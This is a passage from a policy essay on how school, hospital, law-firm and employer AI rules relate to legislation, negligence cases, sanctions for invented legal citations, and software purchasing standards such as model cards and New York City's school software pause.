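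The Oklahoma limits resemble rules that some schools and universities had already set, such as ETH Zurich's ban on leaving grading entirely to AI. But FutureEd describes similar limits in West Virginia and South Carolina bills from the same session, so legislators may have copied one another, used the same model bill or had the same worry. New York City's ban on grading with AI can't have been the source because it came months later.

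Maryland's law gives districts people and tools to carry out their policies, something the earlier mandates neglected. Virginia's pilot programme comes closest to what soft-law theorists recommend, because it could test uses of AI before the state decides which to encourage. Its value for later legislation depends on whether the evaluators publish failures as well as successes, and a programme designed to expand promising tools may attract people who hope the tools work.

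Florida reached a similar point through a rule that its State Board of Education adopted on 16 September 2026. Playlab reports that schools must notify parents about AI tools and offer an alternative to pupils who opt out, and that districts have until July 2027 to adopt matching policies. Now that two states have parental opt-outs, a district elsewhere that wants one can copy official wording, so state law can shape institutional policy even where it has no force.

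### Texas and the NIST framework

Texas House Bill 149, which took effect in January 2026, gives organisations an incentive to follow a recognised standard. The act forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, among other things. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a risk framework that the act accepts. The act names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

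This defence protects a company with a good policy only if the company finds the violation itself, though the act also protects one that finds it through testing or a user's complaint. Since the main prohibitions apply to intentional conduct, a hospital that carelessly bought a biased program might not need the defence. The larger effect may be on paperwork, as lawyers advise companies to adopt the framework in case they ever need the defence.

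Texas Policy Research's *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats* treats the act as proof that institutional norms become law. The group, which favours limited government, finds the same principles in the act and in a report by the American Bar Association, including transparency and reliance on outside risk frameworks. It concludes that once soft law exists, legislators tend to ratify it instead of reconsidering it.

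The comparison doesn't show where the Texas provisions came from. The group offers no evidence that legislators used the bar association's work, and principles as broad as transparency appear in hundreds of documents. By the group's own account, legislators also cut down a sweeping proposal after objections about overreach, enforceability and constitutionality, which suggests they reconsidered it.

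The NIST framework has a much better claim to influence, because it came first and the act cites it by name. But a government agency wrote it on instructions from Congress. Companies could contribute their own practices through NIST's workshops and requests for comment, but the framework isn't a rule that a hospital or employer made for itself. The Texas act is therefore good evidence that soft law can gain legal weight, but weak evidence that institutional policies can. Private standards could still enter through the act's reference to other recognised frameworks. If the attorney general accepts one from a private standards body, that body will have helped to set the terms of the defence without any legislator voting on its text.

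### Digital replicas in California

California's law on digital replicas meets the test for influence better than any of the school laws. In December 2023, actors ratified their first contract with general rules on replicas, and legislators introduced Assembly Bill 2602 two months later. The contract required a "reasonably specific description" of how a producer would use a replica, and the bill uses the same phrase. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sponsored the bill, which in California means it proposed the bill to a legislator and campaigned for it. The governor signed it at the union's headquarters in September 2024.

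The law applies to contracts for personal or professional services, whether or not the worker belongs to a union. Suppose a narrator signs a contract that lets a publisher clone her voice for future audiobooks "for any purpose". If the clause doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses, and she had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union contract that covers replicas, the publisher can't enforce it for new performances that would replace her own work. All of these conditions must hold, so a vague clause may still bind her if her lawyer negotiated it.

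The statute copies part of the union's rule and lets the union and the studios keep negotiating the rest. Its ban does not apply to members whose union contract expressly covers replicas. For everyone else, the law overrides broad clauses that producers and publishers might put in standard contracts. Whether a law follows or contradicts institutional practice can therefore depend on whose practice it is compared with.

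The contract probably made the proposal easier to pass, because studios had less reason to oppose wording they had already accepted. But even here, the contract may not have caused the law. SAG-AFTRA had supported legislation on digital replicas for years before the 2023 strike, including a 2020 New York law that protects dead performers, and it could have written a similar bill if the contract talks had failed.

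The law also came too soon for anyone to learn much from the contract. Producers had worked under the new terms for less than a year when the governor signed the bill. The union closed several gaps in its 2026 contract, but workers who rely on the 2024 statute have to wait for legislators to change the law.

### Doctors, insurers and an older statute

Professional bodies have also helped write AI law for health care. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. The law lets insurers use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, can refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. In June 2023, the American Medical Association had called for similar review by clinicians.

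California's 2024 bill took its central text from earlier legislation rather than from a professional rule. An existing state statute allowed only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and the bill reused that wording and applied it to software. The professional body also influenced the law, and doctors' associations have long insisted that clinicians keep control of medical decisions.

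The doctors also wanted legislators to restrict insurers, rather than to enact a rule for doctors' own use of AI. Insurers' refusals took up their time, reduced their income and harmed patients. ProPublica had reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches without opening the patients' files, which gave legislators a reason to act unrelated to hospital AI policies. Sponsorship by a professional body is therefore good evidence of lobbying power but, by itself, poor evidence that a tested professional norm has become law.

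### Laws with other origins

Some AI laws can't have come from the recent wave of institutional policies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the first draft already classed exam scoring and CV sorting as high-risk. The drafters relied heavily on EU product-safety law but also used soft law. The act's preamble cites 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group that the Commission had appointed. As in Ohio, the law built on advice that the government had commissioned.

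Most laws on companion chatbots also originated outside institutional policy. Harm to teenagers, lawsuits by their parents and the news coverage that followed gave legislators reason to act. These laws mostly regulate companies that offer chatbots to the public, and a school's homework rule is of little use as a model for that.

Sometimes a proposed law comes before the local rule it resembles. By June 2026, New York legislators had a bill, A.9190, that would prohibit most classroom AI below ninth grade. New York City's moratorium, announced that September, covers the same grades, up to eighth. City officials may have had the bill in mind, or they may have chosen the cutoff independently, because American high school usually begins in ninth grade. Without the bill's date, a historian might have cited the city's moratorium as its inspiration.

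Local rules can also move away from state law. Maryland's 2026 act was written on the assumption that schools will use AI, and it requires coordinators to work on "productive and ethical use". In October, Frederick County's school board banned student use of AI in every grade. The district can still appoint a coordinator, let teachers use AI and teach pupils about it, so the ban may not break the act. But a legislature promoting "AI Ready Schools" would not have expected it. State officials will have to decide whether such a policy aligns with their guidance.

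Klein reported in January 2024 that Iowa, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming had declined to issue guidance on AI because of their rules on local control of schools. Montana and North Dakota later published guidance, but Playlab's entries for the two states don't describe a mandate. Researchers who look only at states that passed laws will miss those where institutions continued to set the rules themselves.

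Comparable histories that trace a particular AI statute back to a school's, hospital's or employer's rule are hard to find for Asia and Australia. In countries where a ministry sets school policy, schools may have no rules of their own to trace.

### School phone bans

Phone bans have a longer record and are a better example of local rules that preceded state law. The federal education statistics agency reported that about 77 per cent of American public schools prohibited non-academic phone use in the 2019–20 school year. Florida passed the first of the recent state bans in 2023, and most states had banned or restricted phones in schools by the end of 2025. South Korea's national restriction, in force since March 2026, also came after most schools had set limits.

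One Florida school district seems to have influenced state law on phones. A 2023 state law banned phones during lessons, and that autumn Orange County, which includes Orlando, banned them for the whole school day. In 2025 the state extended its own ban to the full day for elementary and middle schools. The timing and content of this change are consistent with the district's influence, though many other places were adopting all-day bans by then.

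Ohio treated phones and AI differently in the same budget, House Bill 96. In 2024 the legislature had ordered districts to adopt a phone policy but left them considerable freedom over its content. About a year later, the budget replaced that freedom with a ban during the school day, which districts had to adopt by January 2026, with exceptions such as health monitoring and disability plans. The AI mandate could also become an order to adopt a particular rule, but nothing in the law requires that.

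Phones are much easier to regulate than AI, because a teacher can see one on a desk and a school can lock it in a pouch. Legislators can also describe the rule in a sentence. An AI rule has to cover software that changes every few months and is often part of programs the school needs. That may be why Ohio's legislators felt able to prescribe the phone policy but not the AI policy.

Legislators adopted phone bans while the evidence was still mixed. A 2016 study of English schools found that bans improved exam results, especially for weaker pupils, but a Swedish study in 2020 found no effect. One of the first careful studies of Florida's ban, by the economists David Figlio and Umut Özek, appeared in October 2025, when most states had already acted. It found more suspensions in the first year but higher test scores in the second. Districts had given legislators a familiar and workable rule,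 and much of the urgency came from worries about children's mental health.

Local practice had also changed direction before the states passed laws. The share of schools with a phone ban fell from about 91 per cent in 2009–10 to 66 per cent in 2015–16, then rose again. New York City lifted its ban in 2015, partly because parents wanted to reach their children, and a state law brought one back in 2025. A legislature looking to schools for guidance in 2015 would have seen bans becoming less common. Large districts have reversed their AI rules even faster, so an AI statute based on current practice could soon look out of date.

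### Smoke-free hospitals

In 1991 the Joint Commission announced that the hospitals it accredits would have to ban smoking in their buildings. The researcher Daniel Longo and his colleagues found that 96 per cent of hospitals complied within two years of the standard taking effect, and about 41 per cent went further than it required. Hospitals had a strong reason to comply because Medicare payment could depend on accreditation. They have no such reason to follow the Joint Commission's AI guidance or seek its AI certification while both remain voluntary.

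Broad laws against smoking at work came later in many states, taking effect in California in 1995, Delaware in 2002 and New York in 2003. Hospitals had shown that large workplaces with anxious visitors and round-the-clock shifts could go smoke-free, but legislators had other models too. Minnesota had restricted smoking in public places by statute in 1975, and many cities had passed their own ordinances before the Joint Commission acted. Legislators also had strong medical evidence that smoke harmed bystanders, including a major 1986 report by the US surgeon general.

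That evidence is the biggest difference between smoking bans and AI rules. A smoking ban removes a known hazard, and an inspector can check compliance by walking through the building. A signature on an AI-written note doesn't show how carefully the doctor read it, so a law requiring signatures might achieve compliance as high as a smoking ban's without the same health benefit.

In the 1980s and 1990s, tobacco companies also lobbied for mild state restrictions that barred cities from passing stricter ones. Health campaigners then had to persuade state legislatures to repeal those clauses before cities could pass stricter rules. The current federal campaign against state AI laws raises the same problem for states.

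## Court cases in which institutional policies count

An institution's AI policy can carry legal weight even if no legislature copies it. If a hospital breaks its own rule and a patient is hurt, the patient's lawyer may be able to show the rule to a jury as evidence of what a careful hospital does. American judges worked out most of the principles for using such rules in negligence cases decades before hospitals bought AI. The best-documented AI rulings concern students accused of cheating and lawyers who cited invented cases. These rulings show how judges read institutional policies, but they apply different legal tests from those in negligence cases.

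### Custom and the standard of care

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them reasonable care (duty), fell short of it (breach), and so caused (causation) a real loss (harm). An institution's rule matters mostly to breach, because that is where the jury decides how much care was reasonable.

Defendants often argue that they followed common practice in their trade. Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic explanation of why that may not be enough. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a reliable radio. Four other tugs in the area did, and they heard the storm warnings and anchored safely, according to Petersen's case brief, *The T.J. Hooper*. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly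 lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In his view, common practice is usually reasonable, but courts make the final decision. The tugs' owner had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss, because the barges had also been unfit for the voyage.

As with the tug radio, a court could find a hospital careless for skipping local validation if testing was cheap and the danger serious, even if many other hospitals skipped it too.

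A hospital's own rules became important evidence in an Illinois case. In November 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Darling's toes turned dark, then cold and numb. The hospital never required the doctor to consult a specialist, and surgeons elsewhere eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

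In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the hospital argued that it had no power to tell doctors how to practise medicine and only had to match the care at other local hospitals. Darling's lawyers argued that the hospital was liable because it had broken its own by-laws, the state's licensing regulations and its accreditation standards. The state supreme court accepted neither argument in full. Justice Schaefer's opinion treats these rules much like evidence of custom. They helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but they did not settle what reasonable care required. The court upheld a judgment of $110,000. A hospital would find it even harder to argue that it has no power over how doctors use AI, since its own committee often decides which programs they can use.

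Some courts don't let a jury see institutional policies. In 1976 Virginia's supreme court considered whether a patient could use a hospital's by-laws and accreditation rules against a doctor on its staff. Virginia courts had generally excluded private rules since a 1915 streetcar case, reasoning that a company can't set its legal duty to others by writing rules for itself.

English judges give more weight to professional opinion. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Since *Bolitho* (1997), however, a judge can reject a practice that has no logical basis. Guidance from a medical royal college would therefore probably count for more in an English AI case than one hospital's policy.

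### A hospital that skips its own test

Suppose a hospital's policy requires staff to run any new sepsis program silently for a month and compare its predictions with patients' charts. The project is behind schedule, so a manager switches the program on without the test. It works badly for patients over 75, who were rare in the vendor's data. It rates an 80-year-old man as low risk, so nurses check him less often. He gets antibiotics six hours late and loses a leg. His lawyer obtains the policy and the manager's email.

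| What the patient must prove | What the policy adds | What else he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Little, since hospitals already owe patients reasonable care | Proof that he was a patient |
| Breach | Evidence that the hospital knew of the risk and thought the test practical | Usually an expert on what a careful hospital would have done |
| Causation | Almost nothing | Evidence that the test would have exposed the fault and that earlier treatment would have saved the leg |
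| Harm | Nothing | Medical records and the cost of his care |

The policy is strong evidence of breach. Because its own committee required the test, the hospital can hardly claim that the test was impractical or that nobody knew accuracy varies between hospitals. The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance would also help the patient because it recommends local checks. A jury could still find that the hospital took reasonable care in another way, for example by getting test results from a similar hospital nearby.

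The patient must also show that skipping the test made a difference. If the hospital normally treats 40 patients over 75 for sepsis a month and the program would have missed 24 of them, a one-month test would almost certainly have exposed the fault. But if the program fails only for patients on a particular drug, and the hospital treats about one such patient a year, the test would probably have included none of them, so skipping it made no difference.

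The patient may lose even if the test would probably have found the fault. Suppose the test would have had an 80 per cent chance of exposing it. If it had, there is an 80 per cent chance that the hospital would have kept the program off and nurses would have caught the infection in time. Earlier treatment would then have had a 70 per cent chance of saving the leg. Each step is likely by itself, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 per cent, which falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases. Juries seldom calculate like this and may side with the patient if every step seems probable. Some American states also allow compensation for losing a chance of a better outcome.

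The older cases had unusually good evidence of causation. The four tugs with radios showed what a warning would have done. In Darling's case, the jury could conclude that skilled nurses would have recognised the danger before the damage became irreversible. The sepsis patient may have evidence almost as good, because an expert can run the skipped test afterwards on the hospital's old records. This works only if the hospital or the vendor kept the version of the program in use at the time.

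### The incentive to write vaguely

Suppose two hospitals each test a program on 200 patients. The first hospital's policy requires testing on 500, while the second's requires testing "as appropriate". If the program later harms a patient at each hospital, only the first has to explain why it broke its own rule, although both took the same care. A lawyer who reviewed the first policy beforehand might have suggested replacing the number with a vaguer phrase. That would protect the hospital in court, but its staff would not know how many patients to test.

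Courts have ways to weaken this incentive. Under the approach in *Darling*, the hospital can explain why testing 200 patients was reasonable. Virginia's approach gives an institution that writes a strict rule more protection, but it keeps useful evidence from the jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops a plaintiff from using a safety measure adopted after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so a hospital can tighten its policy without appearing to admit fault.

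Having no policy is also risky. A patient's lawyer can show the jury other hospitals' policies and ask why this one had nothing. In *Darling*, the court upheld the verdict partly because the hospital had failed to require a consultation, so a hospital can be negligent for failing to provide oversight. Vague wording carries a similar but smaller risk. The hospital that promised to test "as appropriate" would have to explain why it thought 200 patients were enough, perhaps without any document showing that anyone had considered the question.

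A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a modest rule that staff will follow. Such a rule is better for patients than an ambitious one that everyone ignores, but it may not require enough testing to find a serious fault.

It is hard to tell how much of the vagueness in AI policies comes from fear of lawsuits. Universities use permissive wording for other reasons too, including respect for instructors' discretion. Elzerman (2026), in *AI governance is a duty of care, not a branding exercise*, writes that universities avoid specifics because they worry about limiting innovation, though he also calls liability "a common source of hesitation". His article is an opinion piece by a lecturer at a university in China. Drafts with lawyers' comments would be better evidence, but legal privilege usually keeps those secret.

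### Students and schools

In December 2023, staff at a high school in Hingham, Massachusetts, found that two students had pasted AI-generated text from the writing tool Grammarly into a script for a history documentary about Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. The text cited books that don't exist, including one by "Jane Doe". One of the students had spent about 52 minutes in his document, compared with seven to nine hours for classmates. The school gave him zeros on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, but let him start the project over. His parents sued, asking a federal court to erase the discipline and raise his course grade from a C-plus to a B.

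In *Harris v. Adams* (Levenson, 2024), the parents argued that the school handbook didn't mention AI. The judge, Levenson, found that its broad ban on "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" was sufficient. He denied a preliminary injunction on 20 November 2024, because the school had given the student notice and a hearing, and because the Constitution leaves grades and minor discipline largely to schools. The next year's handbook expressly banned unauthorised AI, and the parents argued that this showed the old one was inadequate. Levenson called the new wording mostly irrelevant, citing the policy behind Rule 407.

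The ruling favours broad wording, but the school also had evidence beyond the handbook. The student had attended an English lesson where he was taught to use AI only with permission and to cite it, and Levenson treated the lesson materials as proof of what the student had learned. A student who had missed that lesson and used AI only for an outline would have had a better argument. The decision was also preliminary, and Meyer (2024) reported in *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* that the family's lawyer said the case would continue.

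More detailed promises counted against Adelphi University in New York. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, got a zero on an essay after the Turnitin detector gave it an AI score of 100 per cent. He denied using AI to write it, and two other detectors classified it as human-written, but the university found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding on 28 January and ordered the university to clear his record.

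Marber, a state trial judge, relied partly on an email in which the professor had advised Newby to contest the finding. That advice weakened the accusation, but New York judges also ask whether a private university substantially followed its own rules. In its conduct code, Adelphi promised students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful hearing. Newby had no such adviser, and the official who rejected his appeal had issued the original finding and had not considered the other detectors' results. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic-integrity code applied, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that exempted plagiarism cases.

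This ruling might give universities a perverse incentive to delete the promise of an adviser. But unlike judges in many harassment cases, Marber examined how the appeal worked instead of just accepting that the university had one. If more judges did this, a procedure that existed only on paper would be less useful in court.

A Tennessee disability case had less to do with AI policy than lawyers' accounts of it might suggest. In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (Kethledge, 2025), a federal appeals court on 3 February 2025 upheld an order for 888 hours of tutoring. William, who is dyslexic, had graduated from high school with a 3.4 grade-point average but could not read, or even spell his own name. To write a paper, he dictated the topic, had a program such as ChatGPT write the text, and ran it through Grammarly.

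KJK, the law firm that advises Ohio districts, reads the ruling as holding that AI tools that do a student's work can deny the education guaranteed by federal disability law, which goes somewhat beyond the opinion. The school failed William mainly by giving him an education plan that aimed at fluent reading without teaching him how letters make sounds and sounds make words. He had been struggling with reading since middle school, well before ChatGPT was released. The plan gave him 24 extra hours for each assignment, which let him use AI at home, but no AI policy was at issue.

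KJK's practical advice is still sound. A school should check whether a tool helps a disabled student learn a skill or hides that the student lacks it. A district could adopt Ohio's model AI policy word for word, follow it exactly and still lose a case like William's, because the law requires instruction suited to the child.

### Law firms and invented citations

Some of the clearest rulings on an employer's AI policy involve law firms. In June 2023, the firm Butler Snow told its lawyers to get written permission before using tools such as ChatGPT for research, and to check every result. While the firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, a partner, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases anyway and added them to two motions without looking them up. The opposing side found five false citations.

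In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded Reeves on 23 July 2025, disqualified him from the case and referred him to the state bar. She released the firm without sanction because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct. Those efforts counted against Reeves, who had "blown through all of his firm's internal controls". Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she also cited the firm's warnings as a reason to impose more than a fine and reprimand.

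Two colleagues got the same sanctions as Reeves even though neither had used ChatGPT. One had filed the motions, and the other headed the practice group and was named on them. Neither had checked the citations, and someone else's breach of the AI policy did not excuse them from their own duty to check.

The judge had some evidence on whether the policy worked. The firm paid outside lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and they found no other fabrications. But the head of the practice group said he had never received a request to use ChatGPT, nearly two years after the firm introduced the rule. His lawyers may have avoided ChatGPT, or used it without asking. Reeves admitted that he had also used it for background research on a witness.

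An Alabama bankruptcy judge treated another large firm, Gordon Rees, in much the same way on 20 November 2025. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that he reprimanded the lawyer responsible but not the firm, which had paid more than $55,000 in legal fees and "took reasonable steps" to address the risks of AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*, the firm had adopted a citation-checking policy that September, and the judge ordered it to give all its lawyers the updated policies and his opinion. Unlike a jury in a negligence case, a judge choosing a sanction can give a firm credit for a new rule because it may prevent another violation.

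These rulings support having a policy, but they would help a hospital less in an injury case. The judge in *Johnson* asked whether the firm itself had acted in bad faith. In a negligence suit, an employer usually must pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if it trained them well. A hospital with an excellent AI policy could still owe damages when a nurse ignores it. The policy would mainly help against a separate claim that the hospital's own management was careless.

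A list of approved tools doesn't prevent invented citations either. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article that legal research tools that search real documents before answering still gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Butler Snow had approved one such tool, CoCounsel, on condition that lawyers check its output. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined a lawyer $1,001 over a filing that contained an invented case from CoCounsel, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. UNC Law Library also reports a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The new requirement resembles the firms' checking rules, but it also restates what judges already expected.

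The number of cases has grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count in Charlotin's database at about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Law firms' policies can cover only some of the people involved. In a May 2026 version of the database, 28 of the 50 newest entries involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator, too, had relied on authorities that don't exist.

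### Hospitals, insurers and other employers

Rulings on hospitals' AI policies are much harder to find than rulings on law firms' policies, so *Darling* remains the best guide to how an American court might treat a hospital's AI policy. In a fairly similar case, patients' families alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth had used an algorithm to cut off nursing care too early. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let the contract claims continue. The insurer's plan documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and did not mention AI. The judge did not decide whether the insurer had broken that promise, but the ruling shows that patients can sometimes sue over an organisation's written description of its process without proving negligence.

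In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older job applicants pursue a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. An employer in a similar case might cite a policy that requires a person to review every rejection. The policy would help only if people did the reviews, and even then federal law can hold an employer liable for a discriminatory effect that nobody intended.

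### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Most civil disputes end in a settlement, often a confidential one. Darling's doctor settled for $40,000 before the trial, so the jury decided only the hospital's liability. If a patient's lawyer found an email that approved launching an untested sepsis program, the hospital would have a strong reason to settle before the email became public. Policies may therefore have their greatest effect in cases that produce no published opinion. A patient with a weaker claim may not find a lawyer, because malpractice cases are expensive and the lawyer usually gets paid only if the patient wins.

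Lawyers' mistakes are overrepresented because a judge can look up an invented citation in minutes and impose a sanction without anyone having to prove an injury. An AI error in a medical record is harder to see, and the patient may never learn that the hospital used AI. Courts have issued more than 2,000 rulings on invented material and few judgments on AI injuries, but this difference doesn't show that AI causes more trouble in courtrooms than in hospitals.

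Injury cases also take years. The barges sank in 1928 and Hand ruled in 1932, while Darling broke his leg in 1960 and won his final appeal in 1965. American hospitals adopted generative AI widely only in 2025, so on a similar schedule the first appeals over harm from those tools would end around 2030. By then a hospital may have rewritten its policy several times, and the court will need to know which version applied when the patient was hurt.

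## Purchasing and testing, and what they do for safety standards

A hospital may have to wait until 2030 for courts to define careful use of AI, but it can ask for safer software the next time it signs a contract. Most institutional AI policies control only the institution's own staff or students. Buying a product also gives the institution, as a deployer, some influence over the vendor and sometimes over the developer of the product's underlying model.

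### How a buyer sets a standard

A hospital that wants to buy the sepsis program can set contract terms, for example that the vendor won't train on patient records and will give 30 days' notice of any update. It can require documents that describe the patients in the training data. It can demand test results by age group, and withhold the final payment until the program passes a silent test on local records. It can reserve the right to have an outside expert audit the program's logs. It can also refuse to buy. The other four options depend on that one, because a vendor who knows the hospital will sign anyway has little reason to agree to anything.

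A vendor can decide mostly by arithmetic whether to add a safety feature that buyers demand. Suppose that adding a switch to turn off AI costs a school software company $2 million, and that each district brings in $40,000 of profit a year. If 50 districts would actually leave without the switch, the company stands to lose $2 million a year and should build it. If only five would leave, the switch takes ten years to pay for itself. Once the switch is built, the company can offer it to every other customer at little extra cost, so a few demanding buyers can raise the standard for districts that never asked for it.

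Contract wording can spread too. In 2018, Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms, which became the starting point for the EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI.

Most American schools require less in their contracts than the hospital in the example does. Vendors usually have to sign a data agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews, according to Education Week. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* argues that these processes suit conventional software. They rarely require a structured review of the training data or of how well a tool works for different groups of pupils. Thousands of districts also negotiate alone with companies that know far more than they do.

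### New York's pause on school software

On 6 July 2026 the New York City schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, asked principals to stop buying educational software until the district had finished its AI guidance. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reports that he exempted software for mandated services and for opening schools in September. The pause could still affect programs that schools had used for years, since many need a new purchase order every summer. One principal complained that schools had already built their budgets around these programs.

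The district didn't know exactly what it was pausing. At a City Council hearing in June, officials had struggled to say how many schools used products with AI, or which ones. Schools make most of these purchases themselves and the district doesn't always track them, so it sent out a survey. A buyer can't enforce a standard on software it doesn't know it has. In September the City of New York (2026) announced a reform of school purchasing, which includes replacing contract software that had gone more than 20 years without a meaningful update.

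The standard was also unfinished. Under the September policy, the district will bar any tool that isn't "mission-critical to learning", and Hidalgo lists evidence of instructional impact among the criteria. But Samuels tells families in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that the current review checks privacy and security, and that the district cannot yet evaluate bias or effectiveness. The five tools in the high school pilot all passed the privacy review, but the district is still writing its plan to evaluate whether they help students learn.

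The mayor didn't name the 38 products whose AI the district had to turn off. Chalkbeat obtained the list after more than a month of requests (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). It included a chatbot that the Education Department had developed itself. Several companies insisted that their products didn't contain the prohibited kind of AI. Route Fifty's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that the publisher HMH had already said there was "no student-facing AI" in its elementary reading curriculum.

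A handful of companies told Chalkbeat that they had turned off the AI in their products and that the district had cleared them. This took about seven weeks. It is the most direct evidence in this case that a large buyer can change what a vendor supplies. Other districts may still get the AI features, because a company can turn them off for just one customer.

### Model documentation for hospitals

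American hospitals have had more documentation than schools because the federal government required it. A 2023 rule from the health department covered AI and other predictive tools supplied with certified health-record software, which more than 96 per cent of hospitals use (HHS, 2023). Since January 2025, vendors have had to make a set of 31 facts about each tool, known as a model card, available to its users. The facts include who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

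The model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026, under a final rule that ONC, the department's health-technology office, released on 26 October. Vendors will also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools. ONC had first proposed to eliminate 34 of its 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026) but removed 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back, but the final rule still ends the model card requirement.

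Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on hospital AI, gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

The first reason is true but overlooks who used the cards. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' actual readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. A committee like Advocate Health's needs the facts on the cards before a nurse sees an alert. The FDA doesn't review many of the tools inside record software, so its reviews can't replace the cards for those tools.

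After 28 December, a hospital will have a right to this information only if its contract provides one. Vendors have already written cards for their existing tools and could easily keep sharing them, though they may not update them. A large health system like Kaiser Permanente has the bargaining power to insist on a contractual right. An independent hospital can copy contract terms from CHAI's playbooks but lacks that power, and independent hospitals already test their models least.

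A buyer can learn things from audit records that no model card would include. In a six-state Medicare pilot called WISeR, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, over problems such as late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. In Texas the software approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians' reviews of the rest raised the total to 84 per cent, which means they approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the software did not. Some of these may be doubtful cases that the software was meant to pass to a person. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, so a buyer has good reason to check the records. The public knows about these findings only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights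 group, sued for the records.

### Business chatbots after the 2023 restrictions

The best-known claim that buyers changed an AI product is about chatbots sold to businesses with a promise not to train on their data. Judging by the dates, Samsung and Apple deserve only part of the credit for these products, which appeared after the corporate restrictions of 2023.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
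| February | JPMorgan restricts ChatGPT |
| 1 March | OpenAI stops training by default on data that customers send through its API, the interface for building its models into other software |
| 31 March | Italy's data-protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data |
| 25 April | OpenAI lets ChatGPT users turn off training on their chats and says a business subscription is coming |
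| May | Samsung's and Apple's restrictions become public |
| 18 July | Microsoft announces Bing Chat Enterprise |
| 28 August | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise |

OpenAI made its first change about a week after the news from JPMorgan and well before Samsung or Apple acted, and attributed it to six months of developer feedback. It made the April change while trying to satisfy the Italian regulator, which had legal powers that no customer had. Microsoft said in July that corporate customers were keen to use AI but worried that their data would not be protected. In August OpenAI said business leaders wanted a simple and safe way to give ChatGPT to their staff. Neither company credited a particular ban.

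So companies' demand for confidentiality probably shaped these products, and the bans were its most visible sign. Both suppliers also had a commercial motive, since businesses would pay for the safer version. But OpenAI kept training on ordinary users' chats unless they opted out, so a nurse using a free chatbot on a personal phone gained little. The new terms also covered only the handling of data, and businesses still got much the same models, with the same tendency to make things up.

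### What suppliers give schools and what they refuse

Some supporters of school bans similarly argue in Education Week that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features of their products. Events since September 2026 support this for some companies but not others.

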